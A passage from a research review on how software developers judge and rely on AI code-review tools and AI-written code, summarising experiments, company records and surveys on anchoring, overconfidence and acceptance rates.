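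The benchmark also gives some idea of how much the bugs found by people and tools overlap. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If GPT-4 and unaided developers had overlapped to a similar degree in Tufano and colleagues' experiment (an odds ratio of about 2.2), developers who were given GPT-4's review and still searched as usual would have found about 66% of the planted defects. They actually found only 50%, which makes anchoring somewhat more likely. The comparison is loose, because the bugs, programs and models were all different.

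Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. People had caught half, and the agent caught 64.2% of the rest. The calculation assumes that reviewers would still catch all the same bugs if they saw the agent's comments, but anchoring would make them miss some. No reviewers saw the comments, so the study did not test this assumption.

### Whether better tools reduce the problem

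A better tool limits the harm that anchoring can do. For every 100 bugs in the benchmark, the best agent caught about 72, and human reviewers had caught about 10 of the 28 it missed. If reviewers relied on the agent so completely that they missed those 10 too, the combined total would fall from 82 to 72, still well above the 50 that people had caught without it. With GPT-4's review in the earlier experiment, the same reliance would have reduced the total from as much as 71% to 42%, which is worse than unaided developers did.

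But reviewers may also check less as the tool improves, and so find a smaller share of the defects it misses. Suppose reviewers find half of the defects a weak tool misses, but only a tenth of those a strong tool misses. They would catch more defects in total with the strong tool, but find far fewer themselves.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers given the complete review were not obviously less thorough than unaided developers. They spent at least as long reviewing and added about as many issues of their own. However, each developer had a complete review for only one program, so they had little chance to learn how good such reviews were. A developer who has seen hundreds of correct reviews may behave differently.

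The missed bugs also matter out of proportion to their number, because many depend on code elsewhere in the project or on knowledge that isn't written down, and often only an experienced team member is likely to spot them. Someone who has learned to trust an agent on small, self-contained changes could easily trust it too much on a large change to a company's own code. To test this, researchers would have to let developers use a tool for weeks and then measure how many defects they find in changes where the tool has missed something.

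## Experiments on judging AI-written code and explanations

Sometimes an AI tool suggests the code itself, and a programmer has to decide whether to accept it. Experiments on this task measure how well people tell good suggestions from bad ones, and whether knowing that an AI wrote the code changes how they treat it. They can't compare people's judgements before and after seeing the suggestion, because the suggestion is what people are judging.

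### Correct and incorrect assertions

One kind of suggestion is an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition while a program runs and raises an error if the condition is false. After a program sorts a list, for example, an assertion can check that no item is smaller than the one before it. Some researchers have proposed that programmers who use AI should review short assertions about what the code must do, instead of all the code. This would save a lot of time, but it only works if programmers can spot a wrong assertion.

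*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell correct LLM-written assertions from incorrect ones. All 86 participants knew Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. The researchers took 26 short functions from a public benchmark and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, which older OpenAI models had written. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct output of the function. Each participant judged ten assertions, seeing the function, a description of what it should do and usually a comment explaining the assertion.

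Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds and was no lower when their answers were wrong. The researchers designed the experiment to study the comments and did not expect this gap, but it is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The participants called about 62% of the assertions correct when only half were, so they leaned towards acceptance. Their trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones hurt their accuracy more. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate people's ability to distinguish two things from their preference for one answer. It implies that participants with the same ability but no preference would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly, barely above the actual overall accuracy of 61%. Telling these programmers to be more suspicious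 might only have made them reject more good assertions.

A tool that people use at work would presumably be right more than half the time. Suppose it writes 90 correct assertions and 10 incorrect ones, and programmers judge them as accurately as in the experiment. They would catch about five of the incorrect assertions and reject more than 20 correct ones.

### A mistake with repeated values

The function that produced the largest gap takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion builds its own list and checks that it matches the function's result. To build that list, the assertion goes through the first input list, keeps each value that also appears in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result, and then sorts the values it kept.

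Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result, and drops the 2. That leaves two 1s where the function returned one, so the assertion raises an error.

The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion contains what looks like a check for repeats. That check counts how often a value appears in the result, where every shared value appears once anyway, so it removes nothing. Trying the two examples in the function's description wouldn't have revealed the mistake either. The assertion passes on both because neither has a repeated value in the first list.

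On this function, 90% of the participants who saw the incorrect assertion accepted it as correct, compared with 92% of those who saw the correct one, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The table shows acceptance rates for the five functions that Kaufman and colleagues chose for a follow-up study.

| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
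|---|---|---|
| Finds the values that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |

In the top three rows, participants accepted both versions about equally often. They accepted most assertions about shared values and rejected most assertions about brackets, whether or not they were correct. Participants may have judged the assertions by how plausible they looked. These are extreme cases, because the researchers picked the three functions with the largest accuracy gaps and the two with the smallest. On average, only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the percentages are rough.

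Participants did much better with the assertions about three integers. They could compare both versions with the description one condition at a time, and the incorrect version left out the requirement that the numbers be integers. The follow-up study suggests that a missing condition is easier to notice than one that is present but doesn't work.

### Deference or a general leaning towards "correct"

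Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or finding a mistake may be harder than confirming that there isn't one.

The second explanation would produce a gap even among people with no bias. A single counterexample proves an assertion wrong, but failing to find one only suggests that the assertion is probably right. A reader who finds half of the mistakes and never raises a false alarm would be right about every correct assertion but only half of the incorrect ones.

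Response times fit this explanation, though not decisively. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion, and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Those who accepted it may have stopped checking too early. However, in the follow-up study, ten programmers reasoned aloud, and they often suspected a mistake before working through an example to confirm it. Participants who rejected an assertion may therefore have spent some of the extra time confirming what they had more or less decided.

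"Correct" may also have been a sensible guess. Most assertions in real projects are presumably right, and participants who expected the same here would have had good reason to accept an assertion when in doubt. Participants rejected about four-fifths of the assertions for the brackets function, which is evidence against simple deference to AI.

Every assertion in the experiment came from an LLM, so the results can't show whether participants deferred to AI or tended to accept assertions from any source. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same assertions, attributed to an AI in one group and to a colleague in the other. If both groups accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, deference to AI would not be the cause.

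Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, ran a similar comparison with 385 participants and a different kind of suggestion: a proposed revision to a few lines of code, which reviewers on GitHub and similar sites can accept or reject with one click. Participants reviewed a change containing one of these revisions, either correct or incorrect, labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex.

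This makes a general leaning somewhat more likely than deference to AI in particular. But if half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, only about 96 saw one under each label, and a real difference of 10 percentage points could easily go undetected. The effect of complexity fits the idea that people accept more mistakes when checking takes more effort. However, the incorrect assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were slightly more complex than the correct ones, and this did not explain why people judged them less accurately.

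### Comments that explain the assertion

LLMs usually explain the code they write, and Kaufman and colleagues predicted in advance that explanations would help. Each assertion appeared with no comment for some participants and with one of four kinds of comment for others. The correct assertion about shared values, for example, checks that every value in the result is in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. Its comments were of these kinds:

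- **Exact.** The comment described everything that the assertion checks.
- **Under-specified.** The comment left out the condition that the result has no repeats.
- **Over-specified.** The comment added a condition, that each value appears only once in each list.
- **Incorrect.** The comment described the assertion as checking that the result contains every shared value, which it doesn't do.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, and they took time to read. Participants spent about 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and 105 to 115 seconds on one with a comment.

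Under-specified comments may have reduced accuracy. Participants who saw them were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment. The paper's statistical test compares under-specified comments with exact ones, and its odds ratio of 0.58 implies that participants who saw exact comments were right very roughly 67% of the time. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the evidence is weaker than it looks because three kinds of poor comment were compared with exact ones. Three independent comparisons would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold. The other two kinds did not clearly reduce accuracy.

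Participants were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. One possible reason that under-specified comments misled people more than incorrect ones is that everything in them is true of the assertion. A reader who checks each part of the comment finds that it matches, and may not ask what is missing.

An exact comment only describes what the assertion does. The programmer still has the harder task of working out whether the function should behave that way. Explanations helped people with mazes because they made wrong answers quicker to spot, but these comments mostly gave programmers another text to compare. Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting an LLM's wrong diagnoses either.

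### Confidence without accuracy

In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether they were right or wrong and whether or not the assertion was correct. Asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would therefore have caught few mistakes. The researchers also found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or use of LLMs predicted accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about programmers with twenty years of experience.

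In the follow-up study, intuitive judgements were less trustworthy. The ten programmers made 50 judgements and relied at least partly on intuition in 12, saying, for instance, that an assertion sounded right. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition did not necessarily cause the mistakes, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is difficult.

These programmers were also more accurate than the participants in the main experiment. They got 78% of their judgements right, compared with the roughly 56% expected from the main experiment's rates for the same five functions and the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them check more carefully, as cognitive forcing is meant to do. But their accuracy may also have been higher because nine of the ten had more than five years' experience, all of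 the comments they saw were exact, and a researcher was listening.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an OpenAI model from 2022, so the experiment is poor evidence of how secure current assistants' code is. Users could still be overconfident even if assistants make fewer mistakes, because they would still have to recognise the ones that remain.

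### Telling programmers that an AI wrote the code

Labelling code as AI-written might make programmers check it more carefully. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* with 28 participants, most of them students. The participants had 20 minutes to check and repair each of three Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a system for managing a zoo. Copilot had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts to make it produce mistakes. In the zoo program, for example, it gave lions feathers.

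The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI wrote it.

| | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 58% | 45% |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Time with eyes fixed on text, per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Searches through the code, per task | 4.6 | 2.8 |
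| Uses of Copilot, per task | 11.2 | 6.1 |

Informed participants fixed about seven of the 12 bugs on average, and uninformed participants fixed between five and six. The informed participants also reported more effort. The differences in searching and in using Copilot could be due to chance. Each group had 14 people, so a few strong programmers could account for much of the difference in bugs fixed.

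Tang and colleagues recommend labelling AI-written code. Their results partly support this, but every section of code participants had to check contained bugs, so extra suspicion could only help. The experiment can't show whether informed programmers would also waste time on sound code or rewrite it unnecessarily. Tang and colleagues also counted the bugs participants fixed, not the bugs participants noticed. If informed participants really did use Copilot more, it may have helped them repair bugs that both groups had found.

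Later experiments suggest that labels are less likely to have a large effect, at least among people who use AI every day. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author disclosed using AI and whether they appeared to be a junior or very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. Engineers did rate the same code higher when it appeared to come from a senior author.

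The effect of seniority shows that the experiment could detect the influence of a label. However, the disclosure of AI use was part of a short message accompanying the code, and some engineers may have overlooked it. Among those who left written feedback, 12% mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 3% when the author had not. The experiment measured engineers' opinions of the code, not how many of its bugs they found.

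Butler and colleagues describe earlier research by Gai and colleagues that did find a penalty for AI use. Reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, and almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, and a label adds little information for someone who assumes that most code is partly AI-written. Differences in AI experience could also help explain why the label mattered in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot.

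### How long people look

Labelling code as AI-written may lead people to spend more time on it without changing their verdict. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

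Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line section and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line section. There was hardly any difference for very short sections. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as before. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time without being more thorough. Jump length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, though, since someone can reread a line several times without making longer or shorter jumps.

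Suspicion may not explain the extra time, because the label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used this prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

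The label also changed what some people looked for. Participants who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A label could therefore make a trusting reviewer less likely to find a logical error, even if they spend longer on the code.

Programmers spend much less time on suggestions that appear as they type. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers while they wrote code with an AI assistant. The developers never looked at about half of its suggestions, and looked at the rest for about 0.9 seconds on average. They left more than three-quarters of the suggestions they looked at unused, so the average mostly reflects quick rejections, and they may have spent longer on the ones they accepted. A glance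 is often enough to see that a suggestion isn't what the programmer wanted, but the participants who spotted the incorrect assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' study needed about two minutes each.

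## Records from companies and open-source projects

Most experiments on code review last an hour or two and use code that nobody will run. Companies and open-source projects keep records of their reviews, which show what reviewers do over months or years, with real deadlines. But nobody designed these records to test for anchoring, and they rarely show which defects the code contained.

### More approvals without a comment

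The most detailed records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, developers were opening about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed around 90% of them to AI in its labels. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

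The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end. The share they approved without a comment stayed at about 50%.

The number of pull requests had tripled, so these percentages do not mean that people were commenting less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the table applies the published shares to both numbers. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded and may not refer to exactly the same months.

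| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and twice as many changes to review, whether or not the AI's comments influenced them.

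A reviewer may also approve code without comment after reading it carefully. If the tool has already flagged an endless loop and the author has fixed it, the reviewer may have nothing to add. Some of the missing human comments are probably ones the tool had already made.

The company's own choices also explain part of the decline. Late in the period, it began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. Changes that received a human comment were finished no faster than before, and the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, which is a management decision rather than reviewer bias.

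### What reverts can miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers were letting more serious defects through. The delegation may have been harmless because the tool checked the code well enough. This is plausible, since the best agent in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

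The other reading is that most of the damage never leads to a revert. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and undo the change instead of fixing it with another one. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a defect that a reviewer could find, and one in ten of the defects that get through leads to a revert. If reviewers go from finding six of the ten defects to finding three, the number that get through rises from four to seven, or by 75%, but there are only 0.3 more reverts per 100 changes. Much of what reviewers comment on is code that is merely hard to maintain, which may never cause a revert.

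The company's record of bug fixes is less reassuring than its record of reverts. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, AI had multiplied the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6 and the number of all pull requests per developer by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to identify in the records.

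To look for new faults, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers whose changes were AI-written opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than other developers. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem mainly to have been busier. This comparison of AI-written code with other code doesn't show whether changes that a person had read closely turned out better than changes that nobody had read.

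The flat revert rate is decent evidence against a large rise in obvious failures, but much weaker evidence about subtle defects. It also can't show that review worked as well as before, because the code changed at the same time. If AI-written code had fewer serious bugs, reviewers could have become less thorough without any increase in reverts.

### Reviewers who checked the AI's patches

Randomised trials inside companies are rare, but *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two from Meta. After a human reviewer comments on a change, the tool being tested writes a patch that does what the reviewer asked. For example, if the reviewer says that the program should check whether a setting exists before using it, the tool writes the check. The author of the change decides whether to apply the patch.

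In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both the reviewer and the author saw the patches. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change than reviewers in a control group without AI patches, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviews took longer as the tool displayed more patches, even when reviewers viewed them without approving or rejecting them. Engineers told the company they felt they had to read and check every patch before accepting a change.

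The extra time is evidence that reviewers were checking the patches. A reviewer who simply trusted the patch could have left it to the author and moved on, and the review would have taken no longer than usual. It might have been shorter, since the reviewer would not have needed to explain the fix in detail.

This does not show that the reviewers checked the patches well, because someone can read a patch for a minute and still miss the mistake in it. Checking was also easy in this situation because the reviewers had found the problem themselves and knew roughly what the fix should do. A reviewer who reads a tool's comment about an unfamiliar problem lacks that starting point.

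In the second trial, the tool still showed the patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could open them if they wanted. The slowdown was no longer detectable. Time spent looking at each change was 1.2% higher than in the control group, and time in review was 0.4% higher. But the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for time in review of roughly −4% to 5%, and the difference between the two trials could be due to chance.

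Authors applied patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second. The reviewers' checking didn't noticeably change how many patches authors applied, though it may have changed which ones. Maddila and colleagues decided that fixing the code was the author's job and kept the patches collapsed for reviewers.

### How often developers act on AI comments

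Published rates at which developers act on AI review comments range from under 1% to about 74%. Most of this variation comes from differences in what was counted.

*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) has the strictest count. The study gave an AI review assistant to 59 reviewers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Ubisoft, a video game company. Only the reviewer saw the assistant's comments at first, and could publish, edit or reject each one. Reviewers published 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. Mozilla's reviewers dismissed 35% as trivial and 33% as incorrect.

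At both companies, those reviewers published about 18% of the model's comments on how the code was organised, but only about 5% of its comments on whether the code worked. Comments about organisation may be easier to verify, or the model may have been better at writing them.

At Beko, a home appliances company, the tool's comments went straight to the author of the change, who had to label each one before merging. The label "Resolved" was supposed to mean that the author had made the suggested change. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) found this label on 73.8% of 1,408 comments. The rate was 55% in one of the three projects and 90% in another.

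Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have chosen "Resolved" just to get rid of a comment. About 1,040 comments were marked "Resolved", but the researchers counted only 157 sets of code changes that authors added after receiving comments from the tool or a person. One set can address several comments, and the two counts may not cover the same pull requests. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that authors acted on fewer than 73.8% of the comments.

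Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined the code instead of relying on labels. They collected AI and human comments from the same 51 GitHub projects and used LLMs to judge whether later versions of the code addressed each one. Those versions addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of human comments. Many comments from both sources made no specific suggestion. Without them, the best tool's rate rises to about 25% and the human rate to about 75%, so vague comments don't explain the gap.

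The newest figures are much higher, but they are again based on labels. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), examined 54,713 comments by three AI tools in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Someone had marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Marking a discussion as resolved doesn't require any change to the code. The label also misses some comments that developers acted on. In a sample of 470 unresolved discussions with a developer's reply, 114 of the replies accepted the tool's comment.

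| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olewicki and colleagues | Comments that a reviewer chose to publish | 7% to 8% |
| Cihan and colleagues | Comments that the author labelled "Resolved" | 74% |
| Sun and colleagues | Comments that later code dealt with | 1% to 19% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Discussions that someone marked as resolved | 55% to 73% |

Better models probably account for some of the difference between the two GitHub studies. They can't easily explain the difference between Beko and Mozilla, whose tools both used versions of GPT-4. The same advice could be accepted at one and rejected at the other. If the tool suggests a clearer name for a variable, a reviewer at Mozilla might reject the comment as not worth a colleague's time, while an author at Beko might make the one-word change because that is quicker than explaining why not.

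### Why acceptance is not correctness

A high acceptance rate can mean that the comments were good or that developers weren't checking them. Suppose a tool makes 100 comments, of which 70 are right. One team checks them carefully and accepts all 70 right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Another team accepts 74 at random, so about 52 of them are right and 22 are wrong. Both teams have an acceptance rate of 74%. Telling the teams apart requires knowing which comments were right, and none of the four studies established this independently of the developers' own reactions.

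A low acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers escaped the tool's influence either. Mozilla's reviewers declined to publish 9.2% of the comments but marked them as useful tips for reviewers, and Ubisoft's did the same with 7.7%. One reviewer said such comments make people search the rest of the code, and that the main benefit is what they find there. These rejected comments apparently helped by directing reviewers' attention, but they might also draw attention away from a defect in another file without changing the acceptance rate.

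Ubisoft's records also show that reviewers took a median of 28 seconds on a comment they published and 16 seconds on one they didn't. That is long enough to judge a suggested name, but probably not to check a difficult claim about what a program does. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment took about two minutes to spot an incorrect assertion in a short function. The Ubisoft reviewers may have needed less time because they were already reading the code.

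After a Ubisoft reviewer published an AI comment, authors revised the surrounding code 74% of the time, compared with 73% for human comments. This is limited support for the tool because reviewers had already filtered out more than nine-tenths of its comments. They also published the rest under their own names, so authors were responding to what looked like a colleague's opinion.

Above all, acceptance rates leave out omission errors. When a tool misses a defect, there is no comment to accept or reject. A team could handle every comment correctly and still approve every defect the tool missed. One developer at Beko worried that reviewers might assume the bot would have flagged any other problem.

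### Human scrutiny of AI-written changes

Reviewers might also give AI-written changes less scrutiny than changes by colleagues, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* summarises earlier research which found that pull requests by AI agents merge faster than other pull requests, but that projects accept a smaller share of them and discuss them in a more analytical and less social way. Fast merging could be a sign of shallow review. But reviewers also reject more of these changes, and the ones they accept may merge quickly because they are simple.

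At the company in that study, AI-written changes got slightly more human attention than others. After the order to double output, people were about as likely to review AI-written changes as other changes, but they left about 9% more comments on them, and the time from first human review to merging was about 20% longer. These figures compare changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. They don't suggest that reviewers trusted AI-written code more. The overall decline in human review seems to have affected both kinds of code.

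An AI reviewer can also change what people submit, which makes its effect on scrutiny harder to judge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's release of Copilot's review tool in February 2025 as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted the tool received more pull requests at first, which gave their maintainers more to review. Later, people submitted fewer, while the number from automated accounts stayed high. Pull requests from people also became smaller, and those from automated accounts became larger.

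After adopting Copilot, projects reviewed pull requests from people faster and those from automated accounts more slowly. The faster reviews may have come from Copilot helping authors fix problems early, from smaller changes, or from maintainers relying on Copilot's report instead of reading the code. Only the last could be a case of overreliance. The slower reviews are weak evidence of how maintainers treat AI-written code, because most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and did not use an LLM.

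GitHub chose the release date, but each project decided whether to use the tool. Projects that expected a large number of submissions may have been more likely to adopt it, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase that followed.

### What the records leave out

Suppose a reviewer approves the payment change from the first section without a comment, and the tool has not flagged the risk of charging customers twice. The reviewer may have traced the path of a failed charge and misunderstood it. They may never trace such paths, or they may have skipped that step this time because the tool flagged no problem. Only the last is automation bias, but the log shows the same approval in all three cases, and nobody knows there was a defect until a customer complains.

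Logs can therefore measure reliance, meaning how often people act on a tool's comments or leave the review to it. Showing anchoring also requires knowing what the reviewer would have concluded without the tool and whether the tool was right.

Comparing reviews before and after a company adopts a tool doesn't solve this, because other things change at the same time. At Beko, the average number of human comments per pull request fell slightly overall, from 0.31 to 0.28, but it fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in one project and rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in another. Someone who saw only one of these projects could conclude either that reviewers were relying on the tool to do their job or that the tool had made them more thorough.

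An outage would give a fairer comparison. If the tool stops working for a day, reviewers have to judge that day's changes without it, for a reason unrelated to the changes. Researchers could compare the reviewers' comments from that day with those from the days before and after. They would still need to find out which defects the code contained, and reviewers who knew about the outage might take extra care.

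### A trial that could detect anchoring

A company could get a much clearer answer by randomly choosing when reviewers see the tool's comments. Reviewers would see the comments immediately for half of the changes, as they do now, and only after submitting a first review for the other half. Meta's second trial shows that a large company can hide AI output from reviewers while authors continue to see it.

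Authors should see the tool's comments in both groups, because they often fix flagged problems before a reviewer starts reading. If only one group's authors could do this, the two groups of reviewers would be reading different code. The trial should also hide the tool's overall verdict from the second group of reviewers, along with any replies or descriptions that mention its comments.

The main outcome would be the number of defects each group found in its first review that the tool had missed. If reviewers who saw the comments immediately found fewer, the comments were narrowing their search or ending it early. If both groups found about the same number, the silent approvals at companies like the one described above would look more like harmless delegation. The company should also count the defects each group had found by the end, because late comments might be easier to ignore.

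To find out which defects were present, the company would need an audit by experts who don't know which group a change was in. They should examine the code as it stood when the human review began, since a successful review removes defects. They also shouldn't depend on the same tool, or they may miss the same defects.

Such an audit would be expensive. Suppose one change in ten contains a defect that the tool missed, and reviewers find 40% of these defects when the comments are hidden and 30% when they are visible. The trial would need about 350 such defects in each group, and therefore about 7,000 changes in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The company with 802 developers produced that many in an average month, but few companies would pay experts to search them all again.

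Planting defects would reduce the number of changes needed to about 700. The company would choose defects that the tool is known to miss, insert one into each change, and block the change from merging until someone had removed it. It would have to warn reviewers beforehand, which could make them more careful than usual. Both groups would get the warning, so the comparison would still be fair, but it might understate how much the comments influence reviewers in normal work. Both estimates assume that each review is independent, so the company would need more changes if a few people did most of the reviewing.

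Randomising individual changes might also fail to show whether reviewers lose the habit of searching for problems themselves, because each reviewer would still do half of their work without seeing the tool's comments first. To find out, the company would have to assign each reviewer to one arrangement or the other for several months, then test both groups on changes where the tool had missed something.

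## Surveys, interviews and observed work sessions

Researchers can ask reviewers or watch them work to learn things that aren't in the logs, such as whether a reviewer was in a hurry or trusted the tool. Reviewers can usually say how many changes are waiting for them, how much pressure they feel to finish and what their team expects of a review. They can't report an influence they didn't notice, and they may often not notice anchoring.

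### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues studied one large software company that gives its developers wide access to AI tools and encourages them to experiment. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table shows how respondents compared reviewing code now with reviewing it before people used AI to write it, leaving out neutral answers.

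| | Agreed, or more than before | Disagreed, or less than before |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
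| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time, their review was less thorough than they wanted. Respondents judged their reviews against their own standards, so someone content to skim would report no problem.

Interviewees gave two reasons for the shift towards design and intent. AI tools clear up many small problems before a person reads the code, and there are now too many changes to read every line. One interviewee said code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

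The shift makes sense if the tool reliably finds the faults that reviewers no longer look for. A reviewer who considers only the design could easily miss the double charge in the payment example, because retrying after a failure is a reasonable design.

### Better reviews and worry about relying on AI

In the part of the survey about AI review tools, 78% of respondents said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. Yet 46% said that, after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% must have reported both better reviews and this worry.

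Those answers are compatible, because a tool can improve a review even while the reviewer contributes less to it.

An opinion survey can't establish whether the reviews improved, especially as programmers are often more confident than their accuracy warrants. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the developers who started from GPT-4's comments found no more of the planted defects, but they could sincerely have said that the tool had improved their reviews. Current tools are much better than GPT-4, so the 78% may well be right.

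The same limit applies to complaints about the tools. In the survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time, but they could only count issues that somebody eventually found.

When they saw AI comments on a change, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Such checks can prevent commission errors but not omission errors. Newman and colleagues also collected strategies for dealing with the problems of AI review. Of the most severe problems, overreliance was the only one for which developers offered no helpful strategy.

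Interviews can reveal mistakes that people have noticed in others. One interviewee said that colleagues had changed their code to address AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, and had introduced problems by doing so. These are commission errors in real work, but a single account cannot show how common they are.

### Who answered

Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code. Only 9% responded, and 6% finished the survey. To keep it short, they showed many questions to only some respondents, so the 71% who reported a shift towards design are a share of 322 people.

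With 322 people, random sampling error is only about 5 percentage points either way. The low response rate could matter much more. Suppose developers whose reviewing had shifted were twice as likely to respond as the others. A true share of 55%, still a majority, would then produce the reported 71%. If developers who worried about relying too much on AI were also twice as likely to respond, their true share would be 30%, not the reported 46%.

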